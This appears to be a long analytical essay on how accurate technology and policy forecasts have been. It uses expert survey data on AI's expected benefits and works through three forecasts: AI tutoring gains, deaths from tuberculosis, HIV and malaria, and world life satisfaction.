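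Kahn and Wiener got nearly half of the list right over 33 years, but they had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive on time, they expected five to ten misses and got about 55. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks this is the most likely reading, because Kahn and Wiener put the innovations they gave even odds in a separate list of "less likely" ones. He also points out that many of the forecasts were vague and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to predict the same things, so it is hard to say how difficult the task was.

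The list was mostly about what engineers would achieve. The economist John Kay, looking back at the same book, observes that automated grocery stores had become technically feasible but people did not want them. He also thinks electronics was the only large area where someone extrapolating from the past in 1966 would have expected too little progress.

Effects seem to be harder to predict than inventions. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so, and experts on a technology were no better at predicting its future than other people. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This makes sense, because predicting an effect requires being right about both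 the technology and how people will respond to it. For example, Negroponte predicted in 1997 that children around the world would go online and that this would end nationalism, but only the first happened.

### Promised benefits of large projects

Planners of railways and dams must quantify the benefits they promise, which makes their forecasts easier to check. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) studied 2,062 public projects built in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013. Ridership averaged 34% below forecast on new railways and 58% below on rapid bus systems. Costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 40% for railways and 85% for dams. The forecasts did not improve over those 86 years.

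The two errors compound. Suppose that a railway promises $2 of benefits for every $1 it costs. With the average shortfall and the average overrun, it would deliver

$2 × 0.66 ÷ 1.40 ≈ $0.94,

so a project that looked like a bargain would lose money for society.

The data do not fully support that conclusion. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, objects that the "benefits" are mostly counts of first-year users, which leave out the value of each journey, effects on people who never took the train, and later growth in demand. Flyvbjerg and Bester reply that early shortfalls tend to persist. Even so, a railway forecast to return $4 for every $1 spent would still have benefits well above its costs after the same errors. The figures are therefore good evidence that planners exaggerate, but weaker evidence that the projects were not worth building.

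Planners do not always exaggerate benefits by much. For roads, bridges, buildings and power plants, the forecasts were fairly accurate on average, and across all eight types of project the benefits came to 94% of what planners had promised. A more widely circulated figure comes from Flyvbjerg, who reports in *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget expectations* that only 0.5% of projects deliver their promised benefits on time and on budget. But a project has to meet all three targets to count, so one that delivered 94% of its benefits a week late would be classed as a failure.

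### Experts' predictions of trial results

Most AI projects for schools and clinics are more like the programmes that social scientists test than like railways. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022), 640 professionals predicted the results of experiments. Several of the experiments tested "nudges", which are small changes in how people are asked or reminded to do something.

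| What the experiments tested | Average prediction | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 53 ways to get gym members to exercise more | 2.5 extra visits a week | 1 extra visit every six weeks |
| 22 sets of text messages about flu vaccination | 4.5 more people vaccinated per 100 | 2.1 more |
| Trials by two large American nudge units | 4.98 percentage points more people acting | 1.61 points more |
| Repeats of published psychology studies | 54% would succeed | 32% |

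In each of the first three rows, a prediction of no effect would have been significantly more accurate than the professionals' forecasts. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, still give a reason not to ignore experts. They analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters again overestimated the effects, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger.

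Experts can rank programmes correctly even when their predictions are no closer to the results than a guess of zero for every programme. If three programmes raise scores by 1, 2 and 3 points and an expert predicts 2, 4 and 6, the errors are 1, 2 and 3 points, the same as for someone who predicts zero each time. But the expert's ranking is correct, and halving the predictions would make them exact. In the vaccination and nudge-unit trials, the actual effect was between a third and a half of the predicted one. A forecaster could reduce an expert's prediction about an AI tutor by a similar proportion, though nobody knows whether experts exaggerate the effects of AI tutors as much as those of text messages.

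It is less clear whether experience reduces this optimism. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), which collected the nudge-unit trials, reports that nudge practitioners predicted the results almost perfectly. Using the same trials, Bowen grouped the forecasters by how many trials they had run and found that even those who had run more than five overestimated the effect by 2.2 percentage points. People may learn less from running trials than from working in the organisation that delivers the programme. In DellaVigna and Vivalt's larger collection, expertise in a field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters did worse.

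*Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues, 2023) compares experts' predictions with the results of a technological fix tried in Pakistan. Provincial politicians recorded phone messages for their constituents, who could reply by pressing keys. The calls were meant to improve how voters saw their politicians and government. The study asked 280 academics and policy researchers to predict the results, with payments for the most accurate. The calls had no detectable effect, and the average predictions were often more than five times the estimates in the trial. The experts also guessed that about half the households would pick up the phone, when far more did, and that half of those would answer the question, when far fewer did.

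Ahrenshop and colleagues then told the forecasters that a pilot had found no effect. Those who claimed no expertise in the subject lowered their predictions, but self-described experts barely changed theirs. The experts may have assumed that the researchers had fixed whatever went wrong in the pilot, although nobody had told them so.

### Predicting how a society will change

Forecasts of AI's benefits usually concern whole countries rather than single programmes, and social scientists have also had trouble predicting change at that scale. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes a tournament that 86 teams entered in May 2020. The teams received about three years of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and predicted each month of the following year.

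On average, the teams were no more accurate than 802 members of the public or three simple methods, such as assuming that the past average would continue. They significantly beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures. In a second tournament, with 120 teams and six more months of data, they did so on five measures. The pandemic made the year unusually hard to predict, both for the teams and with the simple methods. Teams did better if they knew the subject, combined several disciplines, kept their models simple and relied on past data.

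The scientists had their clearest advantage over the public in forecasting life satisfaction, though they did not outperform all of the simple methods on that measure. Extending a steady trend gives one-year forecasts that are hard to beat, but the tournament provides little evidence about forecasts that run to 2040.

### What forecasters expect from AI

The largest regular survey of such expectations is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. The panel has more than 300 experts on AI, economics and policy, 60 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and about 1,400 members of the public. In June and July 2026 the institute asked the panel about AI's benefits under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*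 reports the results. The figures below are the experts' medians, so half of the experts gave a higher number and half a lower one.

Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The experts expect 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. They expect deaths to fall by about a third even with slow progress, so AI should not be credited with the whole fall from today's level. Many doubted that new treatments discovered by AI would matter much in the near term, because people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are weak and families are poor. Some of the optimists thought AI would help by reducing poverty.

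The experts expect life expectancy in the United States, now 79, to be 85 in 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The rapid-progress forecast is a rise of 16 years over 77 years, slightly more than the rise of about 13 years in the 77 years to 2023. Amodei hopes for a lifespan of about 150 within a decade of powerful AI.

The forecasts for economic growth should worry anyone who hopes AI will close the gap between rich and poor countries. If AI progresses rapidly, the experts expect advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, more than double their recent rate of about 2%. They expect developing economies to grow by nearly 6%, about the same as in the 2000s. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, depriving poor countries of their usual way out of poverty. The experts gave developing economies a one-in-ten chance of growing by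 11% or more in 2050, which is still far below the 20% in Amodei's dream scenario.

The experts estimated that American chatbot users would want about $450 on average to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users pulls up that average. As with TikTok, these amounts may also overstate how much better off people are than they would be if nobody had the technology.

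Most groups expect the world's average life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, to rise only slightly, from 5.44 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, however fast AI advances. Respondents noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor COVID-19 had shifted the average much. That is a sensible reason to expect small changes, but a flat average could hide large gains in some countries and losses in others.

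Median forecasts hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's first surveys came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the top quarter of experts expected drugs discovered by AI to make up half of the sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the bottom quarter expected a tenth.

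### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public on a narrower set of questions about the American economy. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with the 2% or less that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect.

The economists reached that figure while expecting AI to keep improving. On average, they gave a 61% chance that AI would make at least moderate progress by 2030, meaning it could run semi-autonomous laboratories and finish programming jobs that take a person five days. They gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, and the experts as a whole expected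 about 4%.

Growth of 3.5% has a precedent in the United States, over the decade to 2001. If growth were 3.5% until 2050, the economy would be 25% larger than with growth of 2.5%. The gains might not reach everyone. In the same scenario, the economists expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth and the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% now to 55%.

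In their survey, Karger and colleagues found that differences in how fast experts expected AI to improve explained little of their disagreement over long-run growth. Experts who imagined equally capable AI still expected very different economies, so better information about AI's abilities would not bring their forecasts together. The economists were also unsure of their own forecasts. In the scenario with rapid AI progress, their typical 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

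A few months later, the LEAP experts gave a figure of 5% for advanced economies, which is higher than either of Karger's figures. Expectations may have risen, but the two surveys also had different respondents and covered different groups of countries.

### Experts have been too cautious about AI's abilities

In 2025 only 23% of LEAP's experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a test made of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of the test, and Epoch AI, which runs it, declared that part saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

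Forecasts for the next few months have also been too low. In April 2026 the research group METR estimated that the best AI could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, succeeding four times out of five. LEAP's experts expected the length of such tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. By 8 May, while the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

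These early results exaggerate the experts' caution somewhat. If experts predict that something will take until 2030, it can happen in 2026 and show that they were too cautious, but nobody can show before 2030 that they expected it too soon. Questions whose deadlines have passed avoid this problem. In the same institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

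The panel has started to raise its estimates of AI's impact. In spring 2026 the institute again asked how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The rise is modest, and the survey came before most of the year's results in mathematics. The scale also counts good and bad impact alike. When the institute asked which kind to expect, 57.5% of experts said AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

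### A misreported survey question

Readers of the first LEAP report learned that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had actually asked what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario best matched reality. That is a question about a future vote. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it came but 10% would choose "rapid" even if it did not. The expert's best answer to the institute's question is

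(20% × 90%) + (80% × 10%) = 26%,

although the expert's own probability is 20%. Some respondents may have answered the simpler question anyway, so nobody can recover what they believed from the published figure.

Commenters on a forum spotted the mistake, and the institute corrected the wording in its report and in *Introducing LEAP*. The error affects one of the 18 questions. It does not affect the 2026 forecasts of deaths and life expectancy, because the institute asked for those quantities directly. But wording can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), by one of the critics, describes an earlier survey by the institute in which a change of wording altered the estimated chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

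### Whether base rates make forecasters wise or slow

Many of the economists explained their forecasts by citing past growth rates and the slow spread of earlier technologies. Relying on the past in this way arguably made experts miss AI's progress in mathematics. But it is supported by the nudge trials, where predicting no effect was more accurate than the professionals' forecasts, and by the tournament, where simple trends did as well as social scientists.

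The two sides are describing forecasts of different things. Forecasters who relied on base rates have done badly at predicting what AI can do, but fairly well at predicting how much a new programme or event will change people's lives. The conditional forecasts separate these two questions, because anyone forecasting for the rapid scenario has to take AI's abilities as given. The results of 2026 are therefore a good reason to give that scenario a higher probability than the economists' 14%, but a much weaker reason to think that forecasts of 3.5% growth or 500,000 deaths within it are too pessimistic.

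However, Wise found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, so a cautious forecast is not necessarily safer. The economists noted that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, which is a good reason to expect little from AI by 2030. But if AI follows the same path, its largest gains could be arriving by 2050, so the delay alone does not justify a low forecast for that year.

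Also, no past machine has surpassed people at most tasks, so even a careful forecaster may be relying on the wrong history. The LEAP experts allowed for this. If progress is rapid, their median forecast is that advanced economies will be growing by 5% a year in 2050, but they also gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%, which the median alone leaves out.

When a forecaster's estimate differs from the panel's, it helps to find out whether they disagree about AI or about what people will do. The panel's forecast of 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 already assumes brilliant AI, so someone who expects far fewer deaths would have to explain who will staff the clinics and pay for the drugs.

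## Three forecasts worked through

The panel's figure of 500,000 deaths is a good claim for testing the whole method. Two other claims pose different difficulties. One is that a national AI tutoring programme will raise test scores by at least 0.1 SD within three years, and the other is that the world's average life satisfaction will exceed 6 out of 10 by 2040. Researchers have run hundreds of trials in schools and have estimated deaths from the main infectious diseases for decades, but they have measured life satisfaction worldwide for only about twenty years. All three forecasts combine data with judgement, and a reader who disagrees with a judgement should be able to replace it and recalculate the forecast.

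### A national AI tutoring programme

Suppose an education ministry plans to give every secondary pupil an AI tutor, starting with some schools and adding the rest later. The ministry could make its promise checkable by forecasting that, after three years, pupils in the first schools will score at least 0.1 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without AI than pupils in similar schools still waiting for the tutor. The average should include pupils who never opened the tutor, because the ministry pays for them too.

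The mean gain in large English and American school trials, 0.06 SD, is a reasonable starting estimate, or prior. The forecaster also needs to know how widely the true effects of different programmes vary around it. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis attribute 68% of the variation in their trials' results to real differences rather than chance. The typical trial had a standard error, meaning the usual size of the chance error in its estimate, of about 0.06 SD. Together these figures imply a spread of roughly

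0.06 × √(0.68 ÷ 0.32) ≈ 0.09 SD.

This rough calculation is probably a little high, because the most precise trials count for more in the 68%, so rounding the spread to 0.10 SD is slightly generous. If effects follow a bell curve with that average and spread, about 34% of such programmes raise scores by 0.1 SD or more.

Now suppose that the ministry runs a pilot, which finds a gain of 0.30 SD with a standard error of 0.10. The numbers are invented, but they are close to the results from Sierra Leone and the 19 universities, where gains of about 0.26 SD had standard errors of about 0.12. To combine the pilot with the older record, the forecaster weights each by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its spread or standard error:

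combined estimate = (prior ÷ spread² + pilot ÷ standard error²) ÷ (1 ÷ spread² + 1 ÷ standard error²).

In this example both precisions are 1 ÷ 0.10² = 100, so

(0.06 × 100 + 0.30 × 100) ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.18 SD.

The combined estimate has a spread of its own,

1 ÷ √(100 + 100) ≈ 0.07 SD,

so the chance that the true effect is at least 0.1 SD rises from 34% to 87%. That would be the forecast if the ministry could deliver the tutor to the whole country exactly as it did in the pilot.

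### Allowing for loss at scale

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis report average gains of 0.05 SD in the English funder's trials under ideal conditions and 0.01 SD in its trials under ordinary conditions, where the programme's developers helped less. The two sets of trials tested different programmes, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much of its gain a programme loses as it expands. In Kenya, the gain from contract teachers disappeared when the government ran the scheme, while Mindspark kept about half of its gain when it moved into Indian government schools. It seems reasonable to assume that half of the pilot's gain will survive expansion, but this is a judgement.

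The obvious next step is to halve the combined estimate, from 0.18 to 0.09 SD, which would cut the chance of success to 39%. But this counts part of the loss twice. The 59 American trials behind the prior all tested programmes under ordinary conditions, and they averaged 0.06 SD as well, so the prior already includes much of the loss. Only the pilot needs the discount. Halving it to 0.15 SD before combining gives

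(0.06 × 100 + 0.15 × 100) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.105 SD,

and a 53% chance of success. (Halving the pilot would also halve its standard error, but nobody knows how much of the gain will survive, and leaving the error at 0.10 roughly allows for that.)

A forecaster who knows that results from promising trials tend to be inflated could make the same mistake by cutting the pilot's result by a third before using the formula. The formula already corrects for lucky results, which is why it lowered 0.30 to 0.18.

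The assumed spread matters more than one might expect:

| Assumed spread of true effects | Chance of 0.1 SD before the pilot | Combined estimate, no loss at scale | Chance of 0.1 SD, no loss at scale | Chance of 0.1 SD, pilot halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 21% | 0.11 SD | 57% | 31% |
| 0.10 SD | 34% | 0.18 SD | 87% | 53% |
| 0.20 SD | 42% | 0.25 SD | 96% | 64% |

If the spread is small, programmes rarely do much better than average, so a striking pilot result was probably due to luck. Someone who thinks AI tutors could be far better than anything in the old trials should choose a large spread, which they can do without changing the average.

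The forecast also depends on the reference class. If the forecaster starts from the English trials under ordinary conditions, which averaged 0.01 SD, the chance falls to 39%. Trials of personalised learning technology in poorer countries averaged 0.18 SD, but researchers helped to run most of those programmes, so that average needs halving as well, which gives a chance of 61%. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the ministry cancels the programme or fails to get it running, the main estimate falls from 53% to 48%. The forecast is therefore about even odds, with anything from 30% to 65% defensible.

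A large trial run by the ministry, with its own staff in ordinary schools, would change this forecast more than anything else. If the trial's standard error were 0.03 SD, a result of 0.05 SD would cut the chance of reaching 0.1 SD from 53% to about 7%, and 0.15 SD would raise it to about 94%.

A small trial would change the forecast much less, provided the forecaster reads it correctly. Suppose the ministry's trial finds a gain of 0.10 SD with a standard error of 0.10. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.30. Because it includes zero, this is a null result, and a newspaper might report that the tutor did not work. Combining the trial with the earlier estimate of 0.105 SD leaves the chance of success almost unchanged, at 52%. If the forecaster instead enters the result as a gain of zero, the chance drops to 30%, even though the trial's best estimate was the 0.10 SD the ministry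 had promised.

### Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria

A fall from 2.5 million deaths in 2023 to 500,000 in 2050 requires an average decline of

1 − (0.5 ÷ 2.5)^(1/27) ≈ 5.8% a year.

The panel's forecast for slow AI progress, 1.65 million deaths, requires only about 1.5% a year.

The starting figure of 2.5 million deaths appears to be the sum of three official estimates, two of which overlap. Human Progress' *Global Tuberculosis Report 2024* (2024) quotes the World Health Organization (WHO) as putting tuberculosis deaths in 2023 at 1.25 million, including 161,000 among people with HIV. International rules class those 161,000 as HIV deaths, so adding the estimates together counts them twice. Without the overlap, the starting figure is about 2.3 million and the required decline is 5.5% a year. The difference is small, but whoever checks the forecast in 2050 should use the same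 counting method as whoever made it.

Agencies also revise their estimates. WHO's 2025 report put tuberculosis deaths in 2024 at 1.23 million, according to ContagionLive (2025). A year later, WHO had lowered that figure to 1.18 million and put deaths in 2025 at 1.13 million, according to *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026). The revision of 50,000 deaths was as large as the estimated decline from 2024 to 2025.

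The AIDS figures come from UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026), and the recent malaria figures come from WHO's *World malaria report 2025* (2025). The malaria figure for 2000 is approximate.

| Disease | Earlier deaths | Deaths in 2015 | Latest deaths | Change per year since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 2.13 million (2010) | 1.74 million | 1.13 million (2025) | −4.2% |
| HIV/AIDS | 2.1 million (2004) | 940,000 | 570,000 (2025) | −4.9% |
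| Malaria | About 860,000 (2000) | 578,000 | 610,000 (2024) | +0.6% |

Deaths from the three diseases combined fell by about 3.4% a year between 2015 and 2024. The Global Fund (2025), which pays for programmes against all three, provides a longer record. In the countries where it invests, the combined death rate per person fell by 63% between 2002 and 2024, or 4.4% a year. If the population of those countries grew by about 1.4% a year, the number of deaths fell by about 3% a year. The Fund has an interest in a good result, but this figure is close to the 3.4% from the separate estimates.

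The recent decline has been more than twice as fast as the decline in the panel's slow scenario and a little over half as fast as the claim requires. If that pace would continue without much help from AI, AI deserves less credit for a low number in 2050 than the gap between the panel's two scenarios suggests.

### Which past trend to extend

The latest figures add up to 2.31 million deaths. Extending different trends from there gives very different totals for 2050:

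| Trend | Change per year | Deaths in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS deaths since their peak in 2004 | −6.0% | 490,000 |
| Tuberculosis deaths since 2015 | −4.2% | 790,000 |
| All three together, 2015–2024 | −3.4% | 980,000 |
| Each disease on its own trend since 2015 | Varies | 1.26 million |
| Malaria deaths, 2015–2024 | +0.6% | 2.7 million |

AIDS shows that a disease can decline at the required pace for two decades. But this trend is measured from the worst year, which makes the decline look faster, and it followed the arrival of effective drugs that donors were willing to buy. The number of people on treatment rose from 7.6 million in 2010 to 32.1 million in 2025. Tuberculosis and malaria would each need a similar combination of effective drugs and donor funding to match that decline.

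The fourth row is probably the best guide to a world without much help from AI. Its total is higher than the third row's because malaria makes up a growing share of deaths as tuberculosis and AIDS decline, so the overall decline slows. On these trends, tuberculosis and AIDS would still kill about 550,000 people in 2050, so the total would miss the target even if malaria vanished.

The world has also missed official targets for the same diseases. WHO's strategy called for tuberculosis deaths to fall by 35% between 2015 and 2020, a target reached five years late, in 2025. New tuberculosis cases fell by 14% in the decade to 2025, against a target of 50%. Africanews' *UN says nearly 40 million people had HIV in 2023* (2024) gives the target for AIDS deaths in 2025 as fewer than 250,000, less than half the actual number. However, these targets were meant more to rally donors than to forecast,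 so missing them is weak evidence about how fast deaths can fall.

### What AI would have to fix

For AIDS, better drugs would add little. According to UNAIDS, 88% of people living with HIV know they have it, 89% of those get treatment, and treatment suppresses the virus in 95% of those who get it. The share of all infected people whose virus is under control is therefore

0.88 × 0.89 × 0.95 ≈ 74%.

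A perfect drug would raise that to 78%, whereas diagnosing everyone would raise it to 85% if the newly diagnosed did as well as those already diagnosed. AI might help to find people who don't know they are infected, but the tests and staff would still need funding. International funding for HIV fell by 18% in 2025, and UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) warns that the cuts are likely to bring the epidemic back.

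AI-driven discovery could help more with tuberculosis. Deaths have fallen much faster than cases, mainly because more patients get treatment, and WHO's *TB research and innovation* (2025) states that the targets for 2035 require breakthroughs such as a new vaccine. Money is also short, with spending in 2025 at $6.6 billion, 30% of the yearly target for 2027. EconoTimes' *India Meets WHO TB Death-Reduction Goal Five Years Late* (2026) describes surveys from 40 countries in which 47% of patients' households faced costs of more than a fifth of their annual income. A vaccine would spare households these costs, but a better drug might not.

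Malaria matters most for this forecast because deaths have stopped falling. The death rate fell slightly between 2015 and 2024, from 14.9 to 13.8 per 100,000 people at risk, but the number of people at risk grew faster. Drug resistance is spreading, and AI may well help chemists find replacement drugs. WHO estimates that control measures still prevent about a million deaths a year, so a large part of the task is to keep paying for tools that already work.

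Fast progress is possible in places. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) reports that malaria deaths there fell from around 3,500 to just under 2,000 in one year. The article puts the fall among young children at almost 60%, but its own figures, from over 2,200 to around 1,300, give about 41%. The figures cover only reported deaths in one country over one year, and malaria varies a lot with the rains.

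### Putting a probability on 500,000 deaths

A tempting way to estimate the chance of success is to list what has to happen and multiply. Suppose that AI must produce better vaccines and drugs, donors must pay for them, and clinics must deliver them, and that each has a 50% chance. Multiplying gives 12.5%, but only if the steps are unrelated, and they are not. A world that takes these diseases seriously will probably do well on all three. Imagine two equally likely futures, one in which each step has an 80% chance and one in which each has a 20% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance on average, but the chance that all three succeed is

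(0.8³ + 0.2³) ÷ 2 = 26%,

more than twice as high. The HIV percentages could safely be multiplied because each one describes only the people who got through the step before.

It is simpler to ask about two cases, as the panel did. The median expert expects 500,000 deaths if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, which is roughly a 50% chance of hitting the target. Given the record on malaria and the state of funding, 35% seems more realistic. Without rapid progress, the trends suggest no more than about 5%. If rapid progress has a 40% chance, the forecast is

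(0.40 × 35%) + (0.60 × 5%) = 17%.

All three inputs are judgements. Using the economists' figure of 14% for the probability of rapid progress gives an answer of 9%, and using 80% gives 29%. A central estimate of about 900,000 deaths fits these assumptions, with an 80% range from 400,000 to 1.7 million.

AI might also reduce malaria deaths by making poor countries richer. But WHO thinks rising incomes have probably helped against malaria already, so the old trends include some of this benefit. The forecast should add only the effect of income growth above the usual rate.

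A steady fall in malaria deaths across several of the worst-affected countries would be the most informative news. In one path to 500,000, malaria deaths fall to 200,000, which requires a decline of about 4.2% a year. That rate is plausible, since tuberculosis deaths have fallen about that fast for a decade. But if malaria still kills 600,000 people in 2035, the target will be nearly out of reach, even if AI has designed many new drugs by then.

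### World life satisfaction above 6

The panel's question about life satisfaction uses the Cantril ladder, on which people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). Some surveys instead ask how satisfied people are with their lives. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) describes both questions as common in international comparisons, so a forecast has to name the one it uses. It should also say whether the average must exceed 6 in 2040 itself, as it must here, or in any year up to then, which is easier.

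The average has to rise by 0.56 points in 15 years, or about 0.037 a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it has barely moved in over a decade. Twenty years of data contain only one full stretch of 15 years, so nobody can count how often the average has risen this much. A forecaster can instead assume a typical yearly change and work out how far it might carry the average. If the changes in different years are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of years. With a typical yearly change of 0.07 points, which is a judgement, that gives

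0.07 × √15 ≈ 0.27 points.

The panel's medians for 2040 centre on about 5.55. The chance of exceeding 6, which is 0.45 points higher, is about 5%. That chance would be 1% if the typical yearly change were 0.05, and 12% if it were 0.10. The record is flat, so the smaller values are more likely.

### Countries that rose quickly

Average life satisfaction in some individual countries has risen much faster than the claim requires. In Bulgaria it rose from about 4 in the late 2000s to about 5.5 in the early 2020s, and in Serbia from about 4.5 to 6.4, gains of more than 0.1 points a year. Gallup, which runs the poll, lists both countries, along with Latvia, Romania and Lithuania, among those with the largest gains for people under 25.

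At Bulgaria's pace, the world's average life satisfaction would pass 7 by 2040. But a forecaster who uses that pace is choosing from the fastest risers among 136 countries after seeing the results. These five countries were also catching up with richer neighbours, and together they have less than half a percent of the world's people. *World's happiest countries 2026 revealed; here's where US ranks* (FOX 11 Los Angeles, 2026) reports that life satisfaction has risen significantly in 79 of the 136 countries since the poll's early years and fallen significantly in 41.

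The world average can stay flat while most countries improve because it gives each country weight in proportion to its population. India has about 18% of the world's people, and its average fell by roughly a point between the late 2000s and the late 2010s. China has about 17% and sub-Saharan Africa about 15%. If all three rose by a full point and everywhere else stayed the same, the world average would rise by

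(0.18 + 0.17 + 0.15) × 1 = 0.50 points,

to 5.94, still short of 6. Africa's growing population will also pull the average down slightly, because people there give lower scores. If the region's share rises by four percentage points and its people score about one point lower than others, the world average falls by 0.04 without anyone feeling worse.

Comparing rich and poor countries gives a more hopeful estimate, but it probably overstates what growth does, just as surveys overstated the benefit of gas stoves. Across countries, people with twice the income rate their lives roughly half a point higher, so incomes would have to slightly more than double, which requires growth of over 5% a year per person. The panel thinks growth of about that rate is possible by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly. However, income per person worldwide has grown by about a quarter since the early 2010s. That should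 have raised the average life rating by about 0.16 points, but the average hardly changed.

Life satisfaction can fall in rich countries too. Among people under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the average has fallen by 0.86 points since 2006–2010, according to Gallup. The World Happiness Report (2026) finds that for girls in Britain and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school is four times the gap between light and heavy users of social media. These are correlations, but they suggest that AI's effect on life satisfaction will depend partly on what it does to friendships and schools.

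AI could also move the average in ways that its short history doesn't show. If the chance of exceeding 6 is 12% with rapid AI progress and 2% without it, and rapid progress again has a 40% chance, the forecast is

(0.40 × 12%) + (0.60 × 2%) = 6%.

A sustained rise in India would change this forecast more than a similar rise in any smaller country, since each point there adds 0.18 to the world average. Trials could also help if researchers gave people in poor countries a capable AI assistant for a year or more and then asked them the ladder question. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A trial with 200 people in each group would then have a margin of error of about 0.47 points. If it found a gain of 0.10, the range would be −0.37 to +0.57, which includes the 0.56 gain needed worldwide. With 3,000 people in each group, the range for the same estimate would be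 about −0.02 to +0.22. Both would be null results, but only the larger trial would be strong evidence that such an assistant cannot lift the average above 6 by itself.
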